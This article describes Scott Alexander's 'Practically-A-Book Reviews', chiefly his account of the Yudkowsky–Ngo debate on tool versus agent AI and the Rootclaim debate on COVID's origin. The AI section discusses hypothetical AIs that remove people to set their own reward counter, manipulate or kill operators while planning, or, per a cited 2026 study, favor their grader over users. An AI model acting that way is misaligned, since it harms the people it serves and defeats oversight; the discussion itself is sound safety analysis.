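# Scott Alexander's "Practically-A-Book Reviews" of online debates

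## What a "Practically-A-Book Review" is

A "Practically-A-Book Review" is an essay in which the American blogger Scott Alexander reviews a long online work as if it were a book. Alexander, a psychiatrist, regularly writes about subjects including medicine, statistics, politics and artificial intelligence on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and before that wrote Slate Star Codex. Two of the essays review debates. One, from January 2022, covers a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo over whether a powerful AI must be a system with goals of its own. The other, from March 2024, covers a debate with $100,000 at stake over whether the COVID virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

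The blog regularly publishes long reviews. Metacast's *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* page lists a June 2025 review of Bryan Caplan's *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* that takes 40 minutes to read aloud and begins with Alexander's tiredness as the father of twins. Readers also write reviews for contests that Alexander runs. Lars Doucet won in 2021 with a review of Henry George's *Progress and Poverty*, and Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* page lists three more essays he wrote on George's economics that December. The 2025 contest was for reviews of anything except books and drew 141 entries. In August 2026 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, which publishes the posts as audio, was releasing the finalists of another book review contest.

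Alexander appears to have published no definition of "Practically-A-Book Review", so anyone describing the format has to infer it from the essays.

### The essays under the title

At least five essays carry it:

- "Dying To Be Free" (2 February 2015), on a 20,000-word Huffington Post article about the treatment of heroin addiction. Slate Star Codex's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2015) is the earliest of the five.
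- An essay on the white paper of Luna, a company that advertised "blockchain-optimized dating". The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) released the audio version on 18 January 2018.
- The essay on Yudkowsky and Ngo (January 2022), in which Astral Codex Ten took on the transcript of an online chat.
- Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* of the Rootclaim debate on COVID, about 15 hours of video. An index of people who recur on the blog, Scene Wiki's *Peter Miller* page, gives the date as 28 March 2024.
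- "Byrnes on Trance" (audio version 11 July 2025), which is Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* of a series of blog posts.

Alexander has used the title for reviews of a magazine article, a company's white paper, a chat log, a set of videos and a run of posts. These have little in common except that none is a book and most are a slog, which he tends to mention. He thought the heroin article could have been a quarter of its length, he describes himself trudging through Yudkowsky's dialogues, and in the subtitle of the Rootclaim essay he says he watched the videos so that readers don't have to (though he adds that they should). He doesn't apply the title consistently, since his later essays on Yudkowsky's dialogues omit it.

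### The simplest case: "Byrnes on Trance"

The simplest example involves no debate. Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI researcher who also writes about neuroscience, published a series in 2024 on what he calls intuitive self-models, the pictures brains form of their own workings. In Alexander's retelling, the series works out the consequences of one idea, that people don't perceive the world directly. Lower brain centres guess at what produced the incoming signals, and the person sees the guess. Sometimes two guesses fit equally well. For example, a well-known animated silhouette of a dancer can seem to spin clockwise or anticlockwise, and when it flips, the new direction looks as real as the old one, although the screen holds only shifting pixels. Byrnes thinks people perceive their own minds the same way. The underlying events are patterns of neurons firing, which people usually model as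 a "homunculus", an inner self who has the thoughts and makes the decisions. In a trance or spirit possession, a person has flipped to a rival model of the same events, in which somebody else is in control.

Alexander explains how a stage hypnotist produces the flip. The subject has to find the new model plausible beforehand, so it helps if the hypnotist seems confident. The subject then relaxes and stops doing anything that feels voluntary, since voluntary acts are evidence for the old model. Next comes evidence for the new one. Watching a pendulum tires the eyes, so the eyelids really are growing heavy when the hypnotist says so. When told to jump in front of an expectant audience, the subject feels pressure to obey because they don't want to spoil the show, but they attribute that pressure to the hypnotist's power. The same mechanism then has to explain multiple personalities, the loss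 of self that people report on ketamine, and Buddhist enlightenment, which is traditionally said to come in an instant, as perceptual flips do.

Nobody in the essay argues against Byrnes, though Alexander notes a few points where they differ. He says that one of Byrnes's postulates, that a self-model helps memories to form, doesn't make sense to him on its own. He also adds that people who believe the hypnotist is in control become more likely to obey because a silly dance no longer threatens their dignity, a step he could find little about in the series. Otherwise he calls the series enlightening, leaves out its discussion of free will and recommends reading the whole thing. Readers learn what the theory would explain if it were true, but much less about how it compares with other theories of hypnosis.

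### The MIRI conversations

The essay on Yudkowsky and Ngo is based on a much messier source. Yudkowsky helped found the field now called AI safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. In late 2021 he argued in writing with Ngo, then at OpenAI, with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and with several others. MIRI published the logs, which people call the MIRI conversations.

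Four terms recur in the reviews. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A tool AI answers questions or does a bounded task without pursuing its own goals in the world, while an agent chooses its actions to achieve a goal. Alexander's example of a tool is a chess engine, which beats every human at chess but cannot drive a car.

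Alexander's example, a chess engine, combines two separate properties, since it is narrow and has no goals outside the board. A system that answers any question would be very broad and might still have no goals, and Alexander counts that as a tool as well. The chess engine also has some agent-like parts, since it plans several moves ahead and sets itself subgoals such as taking the queen. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about how far a tool can grow before such parts take over.

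By Alexander's account, the conversations grew out of Yudkowsky's frustration with the rest of the field, which he believed had understood his criticisms only superficially. He compared his position to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation by adding another pulley. He wanted people to go back to the beginning, and the dialogues were an attempt to break a general disagreement into specific ones. Publishing them was unusual, since leading AI safety researchers mostly have such arguments in private.

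The debates take place in a chat. Participants type a few lines at a time, sometimes before they know what they want to say, and Ngo at one point writes that he is "having a bit of trouble describing this". The moderator, Nate Soares of MIRI, interrupts in brackets to raise objections he imagines future readers making. The published logs also include inline comments, which readers have to follow alongside the conversation. Alexander warns that the Ngo transcript is "very long", and it is only one of the series.

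Length is probably a smaller obstacle for readers than the debate's terminology, digressions and assumptions. The two men use "consequentialist" to mean agent-like, and Alexander has to stop to tell his readers that this has nothing to do with the moral theory of that name. In the chat, what he calls tool AI is "epistemic" AI or "pattern-matching", and agents are "instrumental" AI or are described as "searching for high-scoring results". The two also digress at length about which parts of a cat's brain count as planning when the cat hunts a mouse. Both start by granting, at least for the sake of discussion, that superintelligence is coming and could destroy the world, and Alexander expects most of his own readers to think both of them crazy for it.

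### How the essays are built

The essays follow roughly the same pattern. Alexander explains how the dispute arose, states what both sides accept, puts each side's case in ordinary words, adds his own examples, says what he now thinks, and points readers to the original. The essay on Yudkowsky and Ngo includes all of these steps. The others omit some, usually because the work under review had no material for them.

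The Rootclaim essay gives the longest account of its dispute. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a company to PayPal for $169 million, had offered to bet $100,000 on any of the analyses published by his project Rootclaim, and Peter Miller, a commenter on Alexander's blog, accepted. Alexander introduces Byrnes in one sentence, since Byrnes had no opponent. The Luna essay likewise concerns one company's document, which Alexander introduces with a joking list of dating cryptocurrencies. The 2015 dispute was over treating addicts with the drug buprenorphine, which the Huffington Post article favoured and regulators and rehabilitation centres obstructed.

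Only the Yudkowsky and Ngo essay lists the premises that both sides share. "Byrnes on Trance" does something similar in its opening pages on optical illusions, but those are premises Alexander wants the reader to grant, because that essay doesn't have two sides. In the Rootclaim essay, the points that both sides concede are scattered through the speeches, as when Miller remarks that everyone agrees most early COVID cases went undetected.

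The reviews differ most in how they restate each side. Alexander quotes Yudkowsky and Ngo in long blocks and then explains them, so a reader can check his explanation against the text. For the Rootclaim debate, he writes a series of short speeches under the debaters' names. These paraphrases are lively and easy to follow, but a reader would have to go back to the videos to tell which phrases were the debater's and which are Alexander's. In the 2015 essay, he hardly tries to restate each side. He gives the rehabilitation industry's view as a mock quotation about Jesus and "their Nondenominational Higher Power", and swears at both the industry and the government.

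Alexander relies heavily on his own examples to persuade. In 2015 he described a homeless patient whom about half a dozen recovery houses refused to accept because he was taking an addiction medicine that they counted as a drug. In the Yudkowsky and Ngo essay he imagines a text predictor of unlimited ability, and in the Rootclaim essay he imagines a debate about UFOs. None of these examples comes from the work under review, so a reader who finds one decisive has been convinced by Alexander rather than by Yudkowsky or Wilf.

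Alexander always states his conclusion, but with varying precision. On COVID, he was close to 50-50 before the debate and 90-10 in favor of an animal origin after it. On AI, he says Yudkowsky's arguments changed his mind about tools, but he couldn't say whether the danger is 50 percent likely or 99. He agrees with the heroin article and spends the last third of his essay on what it implies for libertarianism and close-knit communities. He also links to the Ngo transcript with a warning, includes the video of each Rootclaim session with links to the judges' written decisions, and urges readers to read Byrnes in full.

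Alexander rearranges and condenses what people said, whereas a transcript would keep all of it in order. He found the Rootclaim arguments about two early strains of the virus confusing when mixed in with the rest of the genetics, so he moved them to a "Session 1.5" of his own making. He saved the debaters' quarrel over probabilities until after he had announced the winner. In the Ngo essay, he passes quickly over the cat because the neuroscience didn't interest him. This makes the debates much easier to read, but it leaves out the hesitations and half-concessions that show how sure a speaker was.

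In these essays, Alexander goes through the reasoning step by step as an outsider and then judges it. In the two debate reviews, he lets both parties speak at length before he takes a side. An abstract is shorter than any of these essays and usually comes from the authors, who report their conclusion in their own terms. Alexander also writes plenty of rebuttals under another label, and these have a target from the first line. "Contra Skolnick On Schizophrenia Microbes", from the summer of 2025, disputes one blogger's theory that a gut microbe causes schizophrenia.

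Alexander also consults the participants. He asked Yudkowsky how likely the feared outcomes were and printed the answer. He showed Wilf a draft of the Rootclaim essay and included Wilf's objections to it. Miller complained after publication about Alexander's statement that he was "kind of trolling" when he showed a slide with absurdly small odds for a laboratory origin. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander reported that Miller had persuaded him the slide was entirely a joke, and took the blame for presenting it wrongly, but many readers had already held the calculation against Miller by then.

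## How the review restates Yudkowsky and Ngo on AI agents

Alexander opens the 2022 essay by saying that AI safety was doing well. A few transhumanists had started it as a hobby in the early 2000s, and it now had money, teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities, and slow but encouraging progress. Yudkowsky, one of those transhumanists, thought the field's plans would fail. Alexander introduces the comparison with perpetual motion machines at this point.

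Perpetual motion first comes up in Ngo and Yudkowsky's second session, on 8 September 2021, when Yudkowsky is talking about teaching. When he refutes one machine, the inventor designs another, so complicated that the inventor can no longer follow the refutation. Yudkowsky thinks people need exercises to see the general principle, but he doesn't know which ones to give them. Alexander keeps the gist, including Yudkowsky's admission that he has mostly failed to persuade anyone, but leaves out the exercises.

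### The shared premises

In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky and Ngo agree that superintelligence is coming, perhaps too suddenly for anyone to react, and that it could destroy the world. They also agree that an AI is likely to go catastrophically wrong unless its makers specifically prevent it.

Alexander illustrates this last premise with a chess program. Its makers train it by raising a counter in its memory each time it wins. While the program is weak, the best way to raise the counter is to win games. A powerful enough program could do better by getting rid of the people who might interfere and then setting the counter directly. Until it did so, it would play very good chess, and its makers would see nothing wrong. Or the program might have learned something else, such as a preference for boards with more white pieces than black. Alexander compares this with evolution, which rewarded people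 for having children but produced people who wanted sex, a difference that mattered much more once they had birth control.

Alexander doesn't think either man is committed to the chess story, but Ngo accepts less of the general premise than Alexander suggests. In the transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky agree that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult, but Ngo doesn't extend this to every AI above human level. His intuition is that, by default, a theorem-proving AI could far surpass humans without having any goals in the outside world. He also thinks that training on enough examples of obedience might produce something about as strong as the human survival instinct, which he calls a pretty good starting point.

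### The pivotal act

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Once somebody builds it, Yudkowsky expects at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it and can refrain from making it more powerful. After that, he expects too many people to have the code, and somebody to make the AI powerful enough to destroy the world. He concludes that one of the first groups has to use its AI to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act. His example is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

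Most of the dispute depends on this requirement, because it determines how powerful a safe AI would have to be. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. He also thinks that if people could perform a pivotal act without superintelligence, they could do it now.

Alexander quotes the passage about GPUs and stops a paragraph too soon. His quotation includes the warning that this is "not the most alignable act". In the lines he cuts, Yudkowsky explains that he uses the nanomachines only to show how much power an act would need. He has another one in mind that he thinks would be easier to align, but doesn't name it because it is politically unacceptable too. Alexander then uses the GPU plan as his working example, so a reader could easily take it for Yudkowsky's proposal. (The nanomachines distracted people who had the full text as well. One commenter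 under the transcript asked why they would be harder to align than self-driving cars, and another had to explain that the AI that builds them is what needs aligning.)

Alexander also writes that Yudkowsky set out this requirement without much pushback. That is fair for the opening exchange, but later in the transcript Ngo complains that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default", though he agrees to work within it for the time being. He also suggests less drastic acts. AI might help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders slow things down. Yudkowsky answers that monitoring is either politically impossible or too weak to work, and that producing sufficiently compelling evidence amounts to superhuman manipulation,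 which is about the worst skill to try to align. Alexander mentions none of this. The omission partly follows Ngo's own preference, since he said he would rather discuss cognition than geopolitics. But it matters because if one of his milder acts would work, the AI wouldn't need to be nearly as dangerous.

### Tools and planners

Alexander presents Ngo's case as partly a repeat of an argument by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. The argument is that somebody who wants to cure cancer can build a cancer-curing program, as others have built chess programs, without needing a system that makes its own plans. Since somebody else might build an agent anyway, the tool would also have to perform the pivotal act, perhaps by designing the nanomachines or by answering a question about how to stop people building agents. The history of chess programs gives the argument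 some support. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that an AI able to beat the best chess players would be smart enough to give up chess for philosophy, but the programs that have since beaten them still only play chess.

Yudkowsky replies that systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor from 2020, work by memorizing huge numbers of shallow patterns. He expects that solving harder problems will require systems to search for whatever gets a good result, a deeper method that carries over to other problems. For example, human ancestors evolved while doing things like chipping handaxes, but their descendants can prove theorems. Alexander adds that the kind of training that gives a chess engine its planning parts could produce a full agent if applied to something smarter.

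Alexander leaves out Yudkowsky's own illustration, that engineers who train a system to drive red cars get one that can drive blue cars too. Ngo and Yudkowsky return to this example several times. Yudkowsky says that one could in principle build a system that drives only red cars, but that nobody gets one by default, and nobody is likely to work out how before easier methods destroy the world. Alexander's summary, that Ngo hopes for an easy way and Yudkowsky says there isn't one, loses some of that qualification.

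Ngo next proposes a planner. People describe a situation and a goal, and the system outputs a plan without carrying it out. Alexander sees two features that might make the planner safer. It can act only by talking, and it treats every situation as hypothetical, so it would plan the defeat of Voldemort the same way it would plan the end of world hunger.

Yudkowsky isn't reassured by the confinement, since a system that talks to people can affect the world through them. Alexander adds that a useful plan would probably be beyond human understanding, and asks how good his readers are at checking nanomachine schematics. Yudkowsky takes the hypothetical planner more seriously. He says that trying to build such a system is a coherent goal and that the system would be noticeably less dangerous. But he warns that training might not produce it, that a plan that would kill its operators in an imaginary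 case might also kill them in the real one, and that anybody could make it dangerous by giving it the actual world as its hypothetical. Alexander quotes this exchange at length, so here readers get both men's arguments more or less intact.

### Alexander's own example

He then gives an example he found helpful, a text predictor called GPT-∞ that works like GPT-3 but never makes a mistake. Given the opening of a paper that solves the alignment problem, it would complete the paper correctly, which looks like a pivotal act by a harmless tool. It could also correctly continue an account of what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation, so it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. To act as that agent, it would only need the model to be connected to its output. Alexander worries that training could accidentally connect the two, because the agent would get more reward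 than the tool.

This passage in Alexander's essay changes Yudkowsky's argument. In the transcript, shortly before the passages Alexander quotes, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss whether a planning system could avoid being agent-like about its plans. Yudkowsky calls this asking for "nonwet water". He imagines a time machine with no mind, which emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs might kill the programmers, because that would lead to more paperclips. On this view, the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", regardless of the inner life of the system that does it.

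Soares, the moderator, restated the argument afterwards with the example of a business plan. If a plan for a start-up makes its owner rich almost every time, whatever the competition does, it must contain instructions for noticing obstacles and getting around them. A plan good enough to save the world would need such instructions too, whether or not an agent wrote it, and people who tried to stop it or change its aim halfway would be among the obstacles.

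Alexander's GPT-∞ example puts the danger back in a villain that the text predictor models. He thinks the example captures Yudkowsky's remark that the planner is "one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. Yudkowsky was answering Soares, who had pointed out that a planner only describes plans while an agent carries them out. The command would most naturally be one that runs the plan, and people could add it from outside. Yudkowsky also worries, earlier in the transcript, that training could stumble on something dangerous inside the network, so Alexander isn't inventing that concern. But a reader who doubts that a modeled villain could take control may think he has answered Yudkowsky, when his objection applies only to Alexander's example.

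Alexander changes the cat example in a similar way. In the transcript, it comes well before the planner. Ngo wants to locate the cat's goal-seeking somewhere between the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Yudkowsky replies that evolution and failed hunts have adjusted bits all over the brain, which together catch mice even if no single bit is obviously running a search. By the same reasoning, an engineer could inspect an AI's parts one by one, find no planner, and still have a system that plans. Alexander moves the cat to the end and calls it interesting for reasons unrelated to AI. He draws from it a theory of willpower, which he says Yudkowsky only implied. Under this theory, a heroin addict deciding between heroin and food for his child would be weighing two plans by how much reward each kind of plan had brought him before.

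### What became of Ngo's argument

Alexander's review leaves out more of Ngo's position than of Yudkowsky's. Alexander says the central question is whether the winning streak of tools "can continue forever", and that Ngo is hopeful it might. But Ngo's claim is about a limited period. He thinks AI could become much better than humans at understanding the world while remaining less agent-like, and that people could use such systems for alignment research before anyone builds the dangerous kind. Someone who is sure that tools will eventually turn into agents could still agree with him.

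Alexander leaves out a concession Yudkowsky made on this point. Suppose that aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Yudkowsky says there would then be a plausible, though uncertain, way to save the world with a shallow system that had memorized a great many proof patterns. He even thinks a superhuman theorem-prover that isn't an agent would be much easier to build. But he can't think of a pivotal act that consists only of proofs. The two men are therefore closer on tools than the essay suggests, though they differ more over what people would need the tools to do.

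The review also omits Ngo's best question. Alexander quotes Ngo struggling to separate the cooperative part of a plan from the part that works against whoever carries it out, then quotes Yudkowsky's joke about a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part. The quotation ends a few lines later, before Ngo put his question more clearly. About ten minutes after the joke, he asked whether training could tilt a system so that it spends 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. That reply is strong for nanomachines but weaker for more modest work, so the argument again depends on which pivotal act is chosen.

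Near the end, Ngo also criticized how Yudkowsky reasoned. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to grow powerful largely by improving itself, and he concedes in the transcript that capabilities grew a great deal without self-improvement. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was repeating the mistake by trusting one very abstract idea about goal-seeking. They began their next conversation with this disagreement, but Alexander's essay doesn't cover that conversation.

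On 25 September 2021 Ngo wrote out his own position. He expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science while still far from general intelligence. He saw a continuous range between memorizing patterns and understanding, since a system that memorizes enough patterns has to start drawing inferences. Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden jump was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Ngo thought bigger brains, a few small adaptations for imitation and attention, and a rich culture could explain that gap without a new kind of thinking. He argued that AI shouldn't get the same jump later because it learns from human culture from the beginning. He also compared an AI that only answers questions to a chimpanzee attempting science, because neither had been trained to apply its intelligence that way. Beth Barnes, another participant,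 found this unintuitive because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than chimpanzee society and science.

Ngo thought most of the risk came from training that rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He worried less about training on text or on bounded tasks. By the end he rated AI risk higher than he had before the debate, mainly because the government action he had been counting on would take so much effort. He found Yudkowsky's arguments about goal-seeking "less convincing than I expected", though these arguments changed Alexander's mind.

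Alexander gives a fair account of Yudkowsky's case against the planner but adds a misleading example. He barely mentions Ngo's strongest argument, that useful AI might arrive before dangerous AI.

### The verdict and the replies

Alexander concludes that whatever people intend, training a really effective mind to do things for them will probably produce an agent unless they find a way to prevent it. He found the debate oddly short of probabilities, so he asked Yudkowsky for some. Yudkowsky answered that a plan that seems 99 percent likely to work has maybe a 50 percent chance in real life, even if the estimate comes from a very careful pessimist, and that a plan an optimist rates at 60 percent has less than a 1 percent chance. This answer gives a rule for discounting other people's confidence but no estimate of how often a tool would turn into an agent.

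Several of the objections in the comments were good:

- One reader found the distinction between tools and agents artificial, since reinforcement learning just looks for a path that maximizes a reward, and almost any tool fits that description. This hurts Drexler more than Yudkowsky, who says something similar about plans.
- Another thought a computer only calculates and so can't plan. A reply said that brains calculate too, and that planning is a kind of calculation.
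- A third asked why a cancer-curing AI would need to be general at all. The answer was that curing cancer isn't a well-defined mathematical problem and may call on so many skills that general intelligence is easier to build. The person replying admitted to not knowing whether that point comes before or after the cure.
- Some readers proposed stricter confinement, with guards and a welded box, and one pointed out that engineers can look inside an AI. Others replied that acting on its advice already lets it out, and that nobody would build it without meaning to act on its advice.
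- One reader turned the chess story around. An AI that can set its own counter might behave like an addict and never get as far as plotting. A reply granted that most designs might end up that way and said a single exception would be enough, which shows that the danger is possible without saying how likely it is.

Neither debater appears to have published a reply to the essay. Ngo discussed the conversations again that March as a guest on *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022). Yudkowsky had already complained about summaries in a note of 6 November 2021, which Ngo and Yudkowsky placed at the top of the transcript. He asked people not to call any point his main idea, because he talks about whatever the other person is stuck on. He also asked them to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer thinks". Alexander mostly avoids naming a main idea, but he freely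 writes "Eliezer thinks". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote another summary for his Alignment Newsletter, and he and Yudkowsky began their own published conversation by going over summaries of the debate.

### The question in 2026

Companies now deploy their leading models as agents, so the advice to stick to tools didn't predict what people would build. Developers added the outer command themselves. Progress in mathematics wouldn't show which man was right, since Ngo expected superhuman theorem-proving and Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), which tested whether training makes models favor their grader, gives some support to the premise about scores. The researchers taught versions of OpenAI's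 o3 that the grader wanted something different from what users or developers wanted. Versions from later in a training run then sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This leaves open whether Ngo's hypothetical planner would be safe and whether anyone needs a pivotal act.

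## How the review weighs the Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID

The debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo had no judges and hardly any numbers. The Rootclaim debate had both, and each side put up $100,000.

Rootclaim, Saar Wilf's project, tries to settle disputed questions by turning every piece of evidence into a probability. To estimate whether Vladimir Putin has cancer, for example, its analysts started with the rate among Russian men in their sixties, about 14 percent, and lowered it for his healthy habits. They then multiplied the odds for clues that suggested cancer and divided them for clues that didn't. His swollen face, which they thought was six times as common in cancer patients, raised the odds, while his keeping his hair and not vanishing from public view for long periods lowered them. They estimated an 86 percent chance that he didn't have cancer. Many people, including Alexander,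 admire this kind of reasoning but rarely try it in full on messy questions because it is so easy to make mistakes when converting the situation into numbers.

On COVID, Rootclaim favored a lab leak, the hypothesis that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller defended zoonosis, the hypothesis that it passed to humans from an animal. They debated on video in three sessions, each with long opening arguments from both sides followed by three hours of questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the session on genetics.

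The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, and both decided in favor of zoonosis.

Miller was betting a large part of what he owned. He guessed that a fair judge would side with him 80 percent of the time, so the chance that both judges would rule against him was 4 percent (20 percent of 20 percent). As he noted, this holds only if the judges' errors are independent, and two people watching the same debate could easily make the same mistake.

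### How Alexander presents it

In the Rootclaim essay, Alexander doesn't reveal the result until after the closing arguments, so readers who haven't heard it have to weigh the case without knowing who won. But Miller has the last word in all four paraphrased exchanges, which makes his points look unanswered.

Alexander also made a table that puts the debaters' estimates in a common format, and added the judges' estimates after announcing the winner. This was harder than it looks because everyone had divided up the evidence differently. He and Miller argued over whether Alexander was counting the same thing several times by including the general chance of a lab leak, the chance that a pandemic would start in Wuhan and the chance of an escape from that particular lab. In a footnote, he apologizes in advance for any mistakes.

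### The market and the furin site

Miller's case starts at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, about six miles from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The first confirmed patient was a vendor there, and the next four cases and half of the next 40 also came from the market. Positive samples clustered in the corner where traders sold wildlife, including raccoon-dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. China denied that anyone sold raccoon-dogs there, but a visiting virologist had photographed a stall selling them in 2014.

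Wilf thought the market was only where people first noticed the outbreak. In his account, a laboratory worker infected some contacts, the virus spread quietly for weeks, and somebody then carried it into a crowded, badly ventilated market. He argued that doctors found patients with market links because they were looking for them. Miller answered that the authorities began looking for such links only on December 30, too late to bias the earliest cases. He also pointed out that cases at the market doubled about every three and a half days, as they did elsewhere, so there was no sign of a sudden burst.

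The other main argument concerned the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus infect the airways. Deigin said the COVID virus looks like a known bat virus, BANAL-52, with a few scattered mutations and twelve new genetic letters in a row that form this site. None of the COVID virus's roughly 1,500 relatives has such a site. In a 2018 grant application called DEFUSE, the Wuhan institute and American colleagues proposed adding such sites to bat viruses.

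Miller replied that the application failed and assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina. The Wuhan institute regularly published lists of its viruses, and none was close enough to turn into COVID. He also thought the site looked like bad engineering, because researchers normally insert a standard sequence and this was an odd variant that virologists expected to work poorly. Viruses also pick up insertions of this length in nature. Deigin answered that laboratories have backlogs of unpublished viruses, and that the researchers might have wanted to test an unusual site.

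After the debate, early drafts of DEFUSE came out in which the Americans assured their Chinese partners that they could do some of the "assays". Miller said these were tests of how viruses bind to cells, which wouldn't have been enough to make COVID.

### What the market evidence is worth

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. To use it, one multiplies:

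odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Someone who starts at even odds and meets evidence with a factor of 9 ends up at 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

The Bayes factor for the market therefore depends on two probabilities, one for each hypothesis. Miller argued that about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan was a vendor at the market, so a virus from a laboratory had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of first turning up in a vendor. Alexander began with a Bayes factor of 10,000, which assumes that an animal virus would certainly have appeared at this market. Wilf persuaded him that this wasn't certain. Alexander guessed that the market offered about a quarter of the opportunities for an animal virus to reach people in Wuhan, so he divided by 4. He then divided by 5 to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of and for how strongly Wilf disagreed, which left a Bayes factor of 500.

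Wilf disputed both probabilities. He said that SARS had mostly reached people through restaurants and others who handled wildlife more closely, so if COVID had a zoonotic origin, the chance of its appearing at this market was less than 3 percent. He argued that if it had leaked from a lab, the chance was at least 1 percent, because the market was busy, its vendors came back every day, and later outbreaks also had early clusters at seafood markets.

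| | Chance if zoonosis | Chance if lab leak | Bayes factor | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander at first | certain | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% zoonosis |
| Alexander after dividing by 4 | 25% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 99.96% zoonosis |
| Alexander after dividing by 5 | 25% | in effect, 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 99.8% zoonosis |
| Wilf | under 3% | at least 1% | under 3 | under 75% zoonosis |

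In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the physicist Michael Weissman calculated how much Alexander's result depends on this. Alexander's full calculation came to 17 to 1 for zoonosis. All the market evidence, including some smaller items, contributed a factor of 2,200, and without it his other numbers would give 130 to 1 for a lab leak. Changing only the 500 to Wilf's 3 would give about 10 to 1 for a lab leak, and changing it to about 30 would make the two origins equally likely. Weissman's own guess for that factor is about 20, based on how often large outbreaks have started at markets in other Asian cities, and he would then lower it for other reasons.

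### Model error and correlated steps

Wilf also objected in general to odds as extreme as 1 in 10,000. If a DNA test has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching an innocent person, a match is still much weaker evidence than a billion to one, because laboratories mix up samples and people plant evidence. Similarly, the chance of seeing the market cluster after a lab leak can't be much lower than the chance that Miller's reasoning is flawed.

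Alexander agrees but worries about taking this too far. Someone could list a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and, out of humility, give each a 1 percent chance. That would leave the sun only about a 37 percent chance of rising. Evidence can also be strong enough to justify belief in something very unlikely. A lottery winner who cashes the check is right to believe he won, despite odds of perhaps 100 million to one against it. Alexander couldn't find a specific flaw that would let him decide whether to change 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or to 1 in 10, so his division by 5 was a guess.

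In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that he had lost the debate because of his caution. He said he had shrunk his numbers to allow for error and Miller hadn't, so judges who took something like an average would lean towards Miller. He could have put the chance of a natural furin site at one in a million, he said, but had used 1 in 20. Miller's figure for the furin evidence favored the lab leak more than the one in Rootclaim's analysis did, 50 against 30, which made Wilf look as if he had conceded the point.

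This complaint about the arithmetic is reasonable, but it probably doesn't explain the verdict. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence and added a calculation only because it seemed fair after he had criticized Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reached the same result by intuition and by calculation. He thought the numbers made his reasoning easier to inspect without making it more objective.

Wilf's point is a stronger objection to Alexander's factor of 500. Weissman lists conditions that would all have to be true for the market evidence to be that strong, such as that nobody improperly edited the early Chinese data and that the reports of the virus in Italian wastewater in December 2019 were wrong. He says the factor can't exceed the odds that they all hold. That goes a bit too far, since the market could still look suspicious if some of them failed, but it is hard to be 500-to-1 confident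 in all of them. Arguments for a lab leak have the same weakness. Weissman once put the chance that natural evolution would produce one genetic oddity in the furin site at about 1 in 1,500, then raised it to about 1 in 50 after realizing that he had compared the site with the wrong kind of sequence.

Multiplying many probabilities makes such errors worse. On one slide, Miller multiplied the odds of some twenty steps to reach about 10²⁵ to 1 against a lab leak. Yudkowsky calls it the Multiple Stage Fallacy when people multiply this way and forget that the steps may be related. In Alexander's example, a scientist has a 1-in-10 chance of choosing one odd feature for a furin site and a 1-in-20 chance of adding another. If the choices are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 200. But a scientist who is deliberately testing odd sites might well do both. If half of those who made the first choice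 also made the second, the chance of both would be 1 in 20.

Wilf also pointed out that evidence of 10,000 to 1 for one side should hardly ever turn up alongside evidence of 10,000 to 1 for the other, because whichever side is right, the evidence against it must be a freak coincidence. It is more likely that somebody has miscalculated. Alexander found that he had strong factors on both sides and lowered some of them.

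### Six estimates and one belief

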